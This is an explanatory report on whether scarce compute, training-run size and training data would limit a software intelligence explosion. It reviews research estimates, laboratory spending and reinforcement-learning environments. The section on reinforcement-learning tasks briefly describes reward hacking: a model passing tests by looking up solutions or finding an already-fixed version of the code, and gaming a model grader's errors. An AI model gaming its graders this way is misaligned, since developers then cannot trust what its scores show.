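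Davidson argues that AI systems doing research could choose experiments better. Economic estimates measure what happens when a firm has more workers, but these systems could also become cleverer and faster. They could design more informative trials and stop hopeless ones early. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. The median guess was six times faster. If that is anywhere near right, the quality of researchers matters a great deal even when chips are scarce.

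In 2026, however, AI was still weakest at this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) shows that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what the company's coding agents produced. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August. Agents were apparently helping staff run more experiments rather than save compute by choosing fewer, although OpenAI's supply of compute had also grown.

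A second OpenAI report followed in November. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the researchers who trained GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's September model, said all of its core ideas came from people. For its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, some of them developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said his idea started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. This is slight evidence that AI is improving the choice of experiments, but there was none two months earlier.

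In his last major argument, Davidson finds it implausible that unlimited superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress tenfold, and somewhat implausible that they could not speed it up thirtyfold. Ceilings this high would rule out most of the estimates from other industries. This argument is the easiest to reject, because it rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers about what they would do with unlimited labour. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

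He settles on an exponent between −0.2 and 0, and expects compute to matter little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. The formula suggests that compute would matter somewhat earlier. With 900 times the labour, an exponent of 0 gives a thirtyfold speed-up, while an exponent of −0.2 gives a tenfold one, which would still be extremely fast.

Even so, he puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at only 10 to 40 per cent. He defines this as algorithms improving within a year, on the same hardware, by the equivalent of at least 100,000 times more training compute.

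### Experiments that could narrow the disagreement

Ho and Whitfill doubt that further statistical work on the existing data would resolve much, and they propose experiments instead. A laboratory could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how many improvements they find. If teams with a tenth of the chips made nearly as much progress, scarce compute would be a weak constraint. Random assignment matters because a laboratory normally gives the most chips to its most promising projects, so ordinary records cannot separate the effect of the chips from that of the ideas.

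They also suggest testing algorithms that work in small training runs in progressively larger ones. This would directly address the dispute over small experiments, because if small runs reliably predicted the results of large ones, a fixed stock of chips could support far more research. Another set of experiments would measure how much of past software progress came from better data. The more that came from data, the less likely better algorithms alone would be to produce an explosion.

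The main difficulty is cost, because testing whether an algorithm helps at the frontier takes a frontier training run, which few organisations can afford. Ho and Whitfill suggest a cheaper approach, checking whether most past discoveries came from the laboratories with the most compute or from the same few people wherever they worked.

Randomly assigning compute budgets would also measure substitution between labour and chips only near today's ratio of the two, while the disagreement is about ratios hundreds of times higher. AI agents make these higher ratios easier to study than they were in 2025, because a laboratory could now give one team a hundred times the agent budget of another, with equal chips for experiments, and see how much more it discovers.

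### How laboratories divide their compute

If chips are scarce, a laboratory can try to move them from other uses into research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, and $1.8 billion on running models for its customers. The final training runs of its released models cost only about $500 million. Most of that was for GPT-4.5, whose training Epoch AI estimates used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for three to five and a half months.

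The other 90 per cent of research compute is usually attributed to experiments, although some of it went to generating synthetic training data and training models that OpenAI never released. The estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed to investors in September 2024, which included projections for the rest of the year. Epoch AI also had to guess how many years OpenAI had spread some of the costs over.

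The division left OpenAI little room to reallocate. Cancelling every final training run would have freed enough money to expand the rest of its research compute by only about 11 per cent. Turning away all its customers would have increased total research compute by 36 per cent, but the company would have lost its revenue. A laboratory in this position has to buy more chips or get more out of each experiment.

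In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their costs when they went public. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai, compared with 9.6 per cent at OpenAI. MiniMax's share fits the expectation that companies behind the frontier need fewer experiments because they can copy what works elsewhere, but Z.ai's does not.

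The figures measure spending, which overstates how much computation goes into experiments. Chips are idle more often during research than during a final training run, because jobs fail or wait for someone to debug them. Agents that reduce this idle time could allow more experiments on the same chips. The gain is limited, because a chip that is busy half the time can at most double its output.

OpenAI's compute has grown greatly since 2024. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* reports projected spending of about $9 billion on research compute in 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute of all kinds for 2026, roughly triple its total compute budget for 2025. No published estimate divides the 2026 total between experiments, final training runs and serving customers.

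The share that goes to AI researchers is even less certain, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it. OpenAI's figures on its staff's use of agents suggest that the share was still small in the autumn but rising very quickly. In mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher used a little over $600 of agent time a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. OpenAI's November report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day in October, 62 per cent more than in September. The top tenth of researchers by usage each used at least $23,000 a day.

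Average use per researcher was therefore at least $3,260 a day, even if the lower half used nothing. At that rate, every 1,000 researchers would use about $1.2 billion of agent time a year, or 2.4 per cent of the company's compute commitment for 2026. The chips presumably cost OpenAI less than it charges customers. But at 62 per cent growth a month, use increases tenfold in under five months. If that growth continued for even half a year, agents would begin to take a serious amount of compute from experiments.

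OpenAI's staff seem willing to trade compute for AI labour. When asked how much of their team's compute they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median respondent said 30 per cent. In a separate question about headcount, the median was 40 per cent. If research needed labour and chips in fixed proportions and chips were the limit, nobody should give up any chips for more labour. The answers therefore suggest that agents can currently replace some compute, though the questions were hypothetical.

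OpenAI also evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on. In August 2026 it restricted work on its Astra models for security reasons, and the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on those models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers almost immediately reassigned freed chips to other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the decline. OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks diminish. Researchers already dispute how much of Anthropic's recent acceleration came from research compute rather than from better agents.

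## Compute for training new models

The best algorithms may give their full benefit only in training runs larger than any so far. If so, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would improve models far less than past efficiency trends imply, even if testing their ideas took no compute.

### Where past efficiency gains came from

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text, became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular discoveries.

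The researchers began with ablations, swapping one part of a small modern model for its older equivalent and measuring how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. The parts included the optimiser, which adjusts the model during training, and the encoding that represents word order. Most swaps made less than a twofold difference. Multiplied together, the separate gains predict a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, but the modern design as a whole was only 7.9 times as efficient. Including published estimates for changes the researchers did not test, such as better data, brings the total to about 76-fold.

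Most of the missing gain appeared only in comparisons of model designs across a range of sizes. Ten times the compute removes about 19 per cent of a transformer's avoidable prediction error, but only 14 per cent of that of an LSTM, the design the transformer replaced. This difference compounds as compute increases, so the transformer's advantage grew from about eightfold to 29-fold within the experiments. Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold.

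The other change that mattered more at scale was in how laboratories split a budget between a bigger model and more text. Until 2022 the standard advice, known as Kaplan scaling, was to put most of any extra compute into a bigger model. Chinchilla scaling, which replaced it, increases both equally and provided a further 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Gundlach and colleagues can account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 11.7 doublings. The move to transformers and the change in scaling advice supply 10.3 of those doublings (88 per cent).

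| Size of training run | Efficiency gain, 2012–2023 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Small, tested changes only | 7.9 | 1.2× |
| Small, with published estimates for other changes | 76 | 1.5× |
| Budgets of 2023, extrapolated | 3,360 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues' estimate | 22,000 | 2.5× |

Cunningham and colleagues quote efficiency growth of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. The revised extrapolation supports a smaller gap, but efficiency still grew much faster for laboratories that could afford large runs.

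The final experiments took three days on eight chips, and the authors extrapolated the curves to roughly 100,000 times more compute. If the gap between the two slopes were a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain could be anywhere from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The scale-dependent changes still account for most of the gain across that range, so that finding is much more reliable than the 3,360-fold estimate. However, nobody has spent years tuning large LSTMs, and better settings might narrow the gap.

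The finding may understate how much depends on scale. Gundlach and colleagues treat the gain from mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, as a constant twofold. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites studies that put the gain at sevenfold and twentyfold, and rising with compute. It also suggests that reinforcement learning works better at scale, because a model has to succeed sometimes before training can reinforce its successes, but no one has measured this cleanly.

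Data could also account for some of the gain. Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) compares six years of improvements to models and to training text, and on a first reading, the text improvements mattered more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls both explanations plausible and notes that earlier estimates mostly ignored them.

### If training compute stopped growing

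The usual way to model AI progress is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Doubling A then doubles C, however little compute there is. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues replace this with a deliberately extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

A laboratory with A = 50 and T = 100 has a capability of 5,000. If its AI researchers double A to 100, capability doubles to 10,000. If they double A again, to 200, capability stays at 10,000, the square of the training compute, because the smaller of A and T is still 100. Further discoveries don't raise it either. The capability response has dropped from 1 to zero, so the feedback loop has stopped even though research is going as well as ever.

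If compute then doubles to 200, capability rises fourfold to 40,000, partly because the laboratory can now use an algorithm it already had. An outsider who calculates efficiency in the usual way, as capability divided by compute (C/T), would see it rise from 100 to 200 and credit the researchers with a new discovery.

A milder form of this has happened in practice. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models with no change in design. The models' efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't grow when measured against an ordinary transformer. If compute were frozen, transformers would keep their existing advantage over LSTMs, but that advantage would stop growing, so a forecast that assumes 63 per cent annual growth on fixed compute would be wrong.

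Cunningham and colleagues offer a counterargument to their own example. Laboratories may have found algorithms that suit large runs because their compute was growing, which gave them little reason to look for ways to get more out of small runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to algorithms that make better use of the compute they have, as academic groups already do to some extent.

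Academic groups have had that incentive for more than a decade, yet efficiency at small scale has grown by only about 50% a year. This is some evidence against the reply, but it isn't decisive, because an automated laboratory would have far more researchers and would work at a scale that few people have explored. Forethought's notes describe each increase in compute as opening a new pool of possible algorithms. On this view, a software intelligence explosion that began with very large training runs might produce ideas that nobody could have found with smaller runs.

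The notes therefore conclude that scale dependence can be evidence for or against an explosion. Using an earlier version of the Gundlach figures, they estimate that with compute fixed at 10^18 operations, efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months instead of every seven. The slower rate lowers the estimate of what algorithmic progress can achieve without more compute, but scale dependence also makes past progress a poorer guide to what researchers would find at today's scale.

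One proposed international agreement on AI safety would cap training runs at 10^24 operations and also restrict research, on the grounds that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three every year. If most of that reduction depends on ever-larger training runs, a cap alone would stay effective for longer.

### A forecast under slower compute growth

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a compute slowdown would delay more capable agents. It uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a human expert needs for software tasks that a model completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

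In their model, the time horizon depends on algorithmic efficiency multiplied by training compute, and efficiency improves only through experimental compute. The model leaves out research labour, whether human or AI, and so rules out a software intelligence explosion by assumption. Because compute and time horizons both grew at steady rates over the period, they derive that the two growth rates are proportional, so halving compute growth would also halve the growth of the time horizon.

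As a check, they compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, because models in each family share the same algorithms. Time horizons rose fairly steadily with compute over about four orders of magnitude, levelling off somewhat at the top. Including human researchers made little difference, since halving compute growth alone would still cut time-horizon growth by about 45 per cent.

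The forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projection, which The Information reported in September 2025. The projection follows the historical trend until about 2028, after which growth slows. Under this projection, a model reaches a one-month time horizon in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability, it reaches that milestone seven years later than on the trend.

The slowdown delays the longest tasks most, because more of the progress towards them happens after it begins. If the growth rate halves 30 months from now, a milestone five doublings away arrives five months late, but one ten doublings away arrives 40 months late. If returns to compute also diminish, as the levelling off suggests they might, a one-week time horizon would arrive seven years late instead of two.

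In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, METR expected a milder effect because more investment in algorithms would partly make up for scarce compute. Whitfill and colleagues rule this out because, in their model, better algorithms also require more compute.

Results from 2026 have superseded some of these inputs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, though a correction in March lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20 per cent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time at about four months. Under the model, that rate would require compute to grow roughly eightfold a year. OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 are only about triple its 2025 budget, although newer chips provide more compute per dollar. Something besides compute has probably sped up progress, and AI's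 own contribution to research, which the model leaves out, is an obvious candidate.

The starting point has also moved, with METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) putting the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A month of work, about 167 hours, is less than three and a half doublings away. Even at the old pace of seven months per doubling, the leading laboratory would get there about two years after spring 2026, around when OpenAI expected its compute growth to slow. The four-year delay for this milestone now looks much too long. A slowdown could still considerably delay longer projects and more reliable agents.

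### The size of the largest runs

How soon any of these limits matters depends on how much compute the largest training runs already use, and laboratories publish very little about this. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, is one of the better-documented cases. Epoch AI's estimates of its chip count and training time imply roughly 1 to 5 × 10^26 operations, if the chips were Nvidia H100s running at a third of their maximum speed.

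If training compute kept growing at its historical rate of four- to fivefold a year, the largest runs of late 2026 would use between 10^27 and 10^28 FLOP. But a single model can differ greatly from the trend. GPT-5, for example, used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Cunningham and colleagues found little data on training compute for any model since 2024. They especially want laboratories to disclose how much compute goes into post-training, which includes reinforcement learning.

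### Why training takes months

The length of a training run is the number of operations divided by the combined speed of the chips. A run that takes five and a half months on 100,000 chips would take one month on 550,000 if the chips worked together perfectly. A lab that can't get the extra chips can finish sooner only by using fewer operations to train the model.

A laboratory largely commits to an algorithm when a training run starts, so a longer run misses more of the improvements made in the meantime. Suppose algorithmic efficiency triples every year and the model has to be ready by a certain date. A run lasting d years gets compute in proportion to d, but its algorithm is d years out of date when it finishes, so its effective compute is proportional to d/3^d. This is highest when the run lasts about 11 months, or about five months if efficiency grows tenfold a year. In practice, competition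 and better chips push laboratories towards shorter runs.

By the same calculation, faster research favours shorter training runs, which use less compute on a fixed stock of chips. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden examine this in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by simulating a company where AI does all the research and compute has stopped growing. Each simulation draws different values for the initial speed-up, how quickly improvements get harder to find and how far software is from its limits. In about 60 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress at recent rates happens in one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years of progress happens in one year.

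One variant adds the time it takes to train each new model. Every time the pace of software progress doubles, training time has to halve, so the company uses one doubling of efficiency to train models faster instead of making them better. On a rough central estimate for an explosion, the pace doubles after every five doublings of software if training time is ignored, and after every six if it is included. After 30 doublings, including training time therefore makes progress 32 times as fast as at the start, instead of 64 times.

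Including retraining barely changes the results. The chance of fitting three years of progress into one is 57 per cent with retraining and 56 per cent without it. For ten years of progress in one, the chance is 19 per cent with retraining and 17 per cent without it. Training time slows the acceleration, but when progress slows later, the company can lengthen its training runs again, which softens the slowdown.

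This may be too optimistic. A 32-fold speed-up would shorten a three-month training run to less than three days and cut its compute to a thirty-second. If algorithms work best in large runs, such a small run would also lose part of their benefit, and the variant doesn't count that loss. To allow for compute that stays at a fixed scale, Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate of the return to research from about 3 to 1.7. They did so because efficiency in image recognition doubled every 16 months when measured at a fixed level of capability, compared with nine months in another estimate. These doubling times are close to the 13 and seven months that Forethought's notes give for language models. But the adjustment doesn't account for runs getting smaller, as they would in an explosion.

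A company could avoid some of the delay by training an existing model further instead of starting from scratch, but it would have to keep that model's basic design.

### Moving data between chips

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point, because the chips have to exchange results. In each training step, they process a batch of text, combine their results and update the model before starting the next batch. With more chips, each does less arithmetic per step, but the time spent exchanging results doesn't shrink as quickly, so the chips spend more of their time waiting. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but beyond a certain size, increasing the batch further adds little to what the model learns per step.

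Even with unlimited chips, a training step can't take less time than the exchanges between chips that must happen one after another. If a 100-layer model needs 400 such exchanges per step and each lasts ten microseconds, a step takes at least four milliseconds, and a three-month run can fit about two billion steps. At four million tokens (fragments of words) per step, the model can train on at most about 8 × 10^15 tokens. Under Chinchilla scaling, a model should have about 20 training tokens for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), and training takes about six operations per parameter per token. The largest useful run is then about 2 × 10^31 operations.

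*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) uses a more detailed model and gives a similar ceiling of about 10^31 FLOP for a three-month run. In this model, chips start to waste a significant share of their time waiting at about 10^28 FLOP, although larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers could raise both limits. GPT-4.5's training compute was 20 to 100 times below the lower limit, a gap that growth at the historical rate would close in two to three years. Laboratories could therefore start to lose efficiency in 2027 or 2028, though larger runs would still be possible.

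The ceiling falls quickly as runs get shorter. In the example above, halving the time halves both the amount of text and the size of the model that suits it, so the largest useful run uses a quarter as much compute. A laboratory training a new model every day could use only about 2 × 10^27 operations for each, or four to 20 times as much as GPT-4.5. That would take around 80 million H100s, so the laboratory would run out of chips long before the delay between chips became the limit.

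## Data for training

A training run of 8 × 10^15 tokens, the most that three months allowed in the last example, would need more than ten times as much text as the indexed web holds, according to a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI. The estimate was about 500 trillion words, and a token is a little shorter than a word.

Models learn most of their general knowledge from text that people have written. They learn to repair software or fill in a spreadsheet partly by trial and error on practice tasks. The shortages of text and tasks differ because most of the text that will be available this decade already exists, whereas somebody has to build the tasks.

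### Human-written text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) compared the growth of training datasets with the stock of public human text. The 2024 version projects that datasets will match that stock between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers train models on more text than is efficient. Epoch AI was more optimistic in a 2024 estimate that included images, video, audio and repeated use of the same text. It put the supply at the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens by 2030. Even the low end would support a training run of 6 × 10^28 operations, at least six times the size of the largest runs of late 2026 if training compute has followed its trend. Epoch AI expected electricity and chip manufacturing to limit training before data did.

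Mixture-of-experts models have since increased the demand for text. They reach a given quality with less compute, but need more tokens per active parameter to use that compute well. Meta had found that an ordinary model needed about 40 tokens per parameter. *Slowdown After 2028*, a 2025 forecast on the forum LessWrong, estimates that a model needs about three times as many if it activates one-eighth of its network at a time, and six times as many if it activates one thirty-second.

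| Operations in the run | Share of network active | Tokens needed | Passes through 40 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10^27 | All | 160 trillion | 4 |
| 4 × 10^27 | One-eighth | 280 trillion | 7 |
| 4 × 10^27 | One thirty-second | 400 trillion | 10 |
| 5 × 10^28 | One thirty-second | 1,400 trillion | 35 |

Meta disclosed in 2025 that Llama 4 Scout's training dataset contained 40 trillion tokens. The forecast was for training runs of 4 × 10^27 operations in 2026 and 5 × 10^28 in 2028 or 2029.

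Developers can use the same text more than once. In experiments the forecast cites, repeating text up to about five times was nearly as good as using five times as much new text, and up to 15 repeats still helped somewhat. By that standard, there is enough text for the 2026 runs but not for the last run in the table, unless the developer finds much more. A reader of the forecast objected that the experiments used datasets of less than a trillion tokens. A dataset 40 times larger may already explain the same fact in 20 different ways, so repeating it might add much less. This would be easy to test, but nobody in the discussion knew of a test.

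Filtering also helps. In one of the experiments, a model performed better after training twice on the half of a dataset that most resembled Wikipedia than after training once on the whole dataset. Developers already discard much of the available text. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, six times as many as Llama 4 Scout's dataset. Much of the discarded text is presumably poor, so training on it may help less than another pass through the best text.

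### Text written by models

There would be no shortage of training data if models could write text as useful as human text, but training on model output can make a model worse. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) cites a 2024 commentary in *Nature* by Emily Wenger titled "AI produces gibberish when trained on too much AI-generated data".

When models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts are lost first, and each generation loses more of them. Suppose one document in 100,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that reproduces this frequency perfectly writes 100,000 new documents. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them mentions the fact. If none does, a second model trained only on those documents can't learn it, and neither can any later model trained on the second model's output.

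The fact survives if the laboratory keeps the original documents in the training data. Model output can also be excellent training data if something other than the model checks it. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (a news article in Transformer, July 2026) describes how this works in mathematics, where a model writes many problems and the laboratory keeps only the solutions that turn out to be correct. The filter adds information about which answers are right, which the model's raw output doesn't contain.

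Large models can also write training text for small ones. According to Transformer, smaller companies can use this text to multiply their effective compute severalfold. That helps them catch up, but the leading laboratory has no better model to copy.

Synthetic text is a good substitute for human text where answers are easy to check, but it is a poor source of knowledge that nobody has written down.

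### One task in a reinforcement-learning environment

For a report on the business of reinforcement-learning environments, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at start-ups that build the environments and at laboratories that use them. An environment determines what a model can do, such as run code or click buttons, and what happens when it does. A simple environment for programming is a copy of a software project that contains a known bug. The task consists of an instruction to fix the bug and a grader, which in this case is a set of tests that the repaired program must pass.

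The model attempts the same task many times, say 64, and the grader scores each attempt 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. If 16 attempts pass, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the choices in the successful attempts more likely and the choices in the failed ones less likely. If all 64 attempts pass or all fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from them.

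A task is therefore useful only to a model of about the right ability. If each attempt has a 3 per cent chance of success, 64 attempts include at least one success 86 per cent of the time. If the chance is 0.1 per cent, they do so only 6 per cent of the time, and nearly all the computing spent on the task is wasted. A task can also be too easy, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees suggested discarding a task once the model passes it about 70 per cent of the time. Each new model can be trained on the same text as its predecessor but needs harder tasks, so a faster loop would use up tasks faster.

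The grader also has to be hard to fool. A model might pass the tests by looking up the solution online or by finding a later version of the project that already contains the bug fix. Training would then reinforce cheating. The interviewees considered resistance to such tricks the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it took many rounds of checking.

*Slowdown After 2028* raises the more basic question of whether this training creates new abilities or only makes existing ones more reliable. In a study it cites, trained models solved more problems than the original model when each had one attempt, but the original solved more when each had enough attempts, between 8 and 400 depending on the benchmark. The original model could evidently find solutions that the trained models had stopped trying. If this were true in general, environments could never teach a model more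 than training on text had already made possible. But the study covered at most 450 training steps, and the forecast allowed that much more compute might change the result. AI agents have improved enormously since, but laboratories have also changed the underlying models, so the improvement doesn't settle the question.

### What a computer can score cheaply

Code and mathematics suit trial and error because a computer can check an answer in seconds. According to SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor and AI research firm, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to turn GPT-4o into o1, its first reasoning model, and the largest gains came in subjects with checkable answers.

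Even in programming, tests cover only part of the job. *How to fully automate software engineering* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) points out that it is much harder to judge whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has served a customer who couldn't say exactly what they wanted. A second language model can grade such work against a list of criteria, but the model being trained may learn to produce work that scores well even where the grader is wrong.

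Long projects also delay feedback. If a project takes a month, a laboratory can run 64 attempts in parallel but still has to wait a month for the scores. Each score also gives very little information about which of several thousand decisions were good. As an extreme case, Transformer asks how anyone could train an AI to run a company successfully for decades when people can't predict how to do that themselves.

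Physical laboratory work is slow and expensive. A cell culture may take two weeks to grow no matter who designed the experiment, and 64 attempts need 64 sets of materials. A simulation would be faster, but a model can learn from it only what the simulation's builders already understood about the cells.

AI research tasks differ in how long they take to score. An agent that speeds up a piece of code gets a score within minutes, whereas an agent that proposes a new training method gets one only after a trial run. If each trial run used $1,000 of compute, 64 attempts at a single task would cost $64,000. For comparison, Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* puts the compute for an ordinary task at $480 per training run, for 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Each example of a good or bad research decision requires an experiment, so a shortage of data for training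 research judgement is partly a shortage of compute for experiments.

### Spending on environments and experts

Nobody outside the labs knows exactly what they spend on data. Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates, and most published figures combine spending on environments with spending on other work by hired experts.

The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion for research and development compute in 2026. Their interviewees mostly quoted $200 to $2,000 for a task. A copied website costs about $20,000, though one interviewee mentioned $300,000 for a faithful replica of a complex product such as Slack. SemiAnalysis counted more than 35 companies selling environments, and reported that OpenAI had bought hundreds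 of copied websites to train ChatGPT Agent. At $20,000 each, 300 copied websites would cost only $6 million.

Expert data is a larger business. Mercor, which hires lawyers, doctors and other specialists to train and evaluate models, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from foundation model developers. Its June revenue was equivalent to $2 billion a year. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports these figures, citing The Information. Chinese laboratories also buy from American suppliers. The six largest spend about $500 million a year with them, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, which gives no separate figure for environments.

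According to Transformer, AI companies together spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute. The gap narrows if in-house data is included, since some people guess that data generation accounts for around 20 per cent of compute.

Low spending on data is consistent with scarcity, because a laboratory that can't find good tasks at any price will also spend little on them. Barber and Denain heard repeatedly that the hard part was making more tasks without lowering their quality. One founder said that experts were fairly easy to find but difficult to manage and check, and a researcher worried about contractors secretly using language models to do the work. Peter McIntyre, who runs the environment company Trajectory Labs, told Transformer that the experts themselves were scarce. His company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems. The founder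 and McIntyre could both be right, because people who can judge a spreadsheet are far more common than people who can break into a well-defended model.

Cheap tasks also use up compute. Mechanize assumes that a laboratory will use each task five times, which brings the compute cost over a task's lifetime to $2,400. At that rate, $1 billion spent on tasks at $2,000 each buys 500,000 of them, and training on them costs $1.2 billion in compute. The same money spent on tasks at $200 each buys five million, and training on those costs $12 billion. Mechanize concludes that laboratories should pay for better tasks. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells tasks, but the arithmetic does show that a laboratory with a large supply of mediocre tasks soon runs out of chips rather than data.

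### AI systems that build tasks

If AI could build good environments by itself, this shortage would shrink as models improved. This kind of automation has gone furthest in programming. In 2025, *SWE-smith* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues) reported that datasets for training coding agents contained at most a few thousand tasks from 11 or fewer software projects, and that preparing a dataset often took hundreds of hours of human labour. Much of that labour is now easy to automate. A model can add a bug to a working program so that an existing test fails, then set fixing the bug as the task. Breaking a program is easier than fixing it, so the model can produce tasks that it can't yet solve.

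Mechanize says AI already does part of its task creation, and its engineers spend most of their week instructing coding agents rather than writing code. Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, according to PYMNTS's *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (2026), but it isn't clear how much of that spending goes into making training data. Mercor also pays about two-thirds of its revenue to outside experts, so human labour is still its main cost.

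Automation has also produced a lot of rubbish. One laboratory researcher told Barber and Denain that many website copies were buggy, AI-written and useless. McIntyre similarly warns that people who build environments too fast will "just produce slop". If no model can solve a task, somebody has to show that it can be solved, usually by giving it to a second expert who hasn't seen the answer. Tasks made by breaking a working program are certain to have a solution, because the program worked before. It is hard to think of an equivalent way to make tasks about choosing a research direction, because nobody has the right answer to start from.

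### The case that data binds first

What forecasters call "algorithmic progress" includes gains from better data, so Epoch AI considers the term a bit of a misnomer. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) attributes a large fraction of that progress to data.

Millidge's main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It has practically the same architecture and training setup as Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, but performs far better. Millidge thinks this is almost entirely because of the training data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, and Qwen3 on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have drilled it for one exam since birth, and suspects that Llama 2 would still better answer questions about obscure forum posts from 2008.

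Millidge admits to arguing from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes a test: training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute. The small-scale comparison of models and training text described earlier was close to this test, and the text mattered more there too. But small models may benefit more than large ones from careful data selection, because they have less capacity to spare for poor data.

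If Millidge is right, forecasts of a software intelligence explosion credit algorithms with work that thousands of paid specialists did, and an explosion from better algorithms alone is less likely. But this explanation of past progress doesn't settle whether data will run short. The same history would also suggest that progress could speed up a great deal if AI learns to produce the data. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that filtering web text gives a one-time boost, while laboratories can probably expand the supply of data for later training stages and automate some of the work.

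Erdil and colleagues agree that data is the limit and expect laboratories to overcome it. They compare the present situation to training GPT-4 on only the text that existed in 1980, when no amount of compute would have made up for the missing data. Reinforcement learning tends to produce models that are good at the tasks they practised and poor at others, which they attribute to training environments that are too few and too crude. With richer environments, they expect models to become able to learn on the job from their own successes and failures. All three work at Mechanize, whose business depends on laboratories believing this claim. It may still be true, but their essay reports no experiment showing that practising a wider range of tasks makes models better at tasks they have not practised.

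Tom Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, applies the argument to AI research itself. According to Transformer, he argues that research requires skills people learn through experience, such as designing experiments, choosing between research directions and running very large computing clusters. Much of this knowledge exists only in people's heads, or depends on studies that nobody has done. Reed imagines every employee of TSMC, the chip manufacturer, wearing a camera and narrating their work. Even then, he says, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to learn from them would fail, and researchers would need more time to learn how to use this kind of data. He thinks such delays would stretch an AI takeoff by several years.

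Reed's example applies better to manufacturing than to software. A laboratory already has records of its own code changes, experiments and results, so it doesn't need to send someone with a camera to collect data. These records mostly lack the reasoning behind each choice and the results of experiments that nobody ran.

### Learning more from less data

Cunningham and colleagues also report an opposing view, that most algorithmic progress lets models learn as much from less data. If a new algorithm learns as much from 20 trillion tokens as the old one learned from 40 trillion, it has in effect doubled the supply of text. Under Chinchilla scaling, the text a model needs grows with the square root of its training compute, so four times the compute requires twice the text. If training compute grows fourfold a year, data efficiency would have to double every year for a fixed stock of text to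 be enough.
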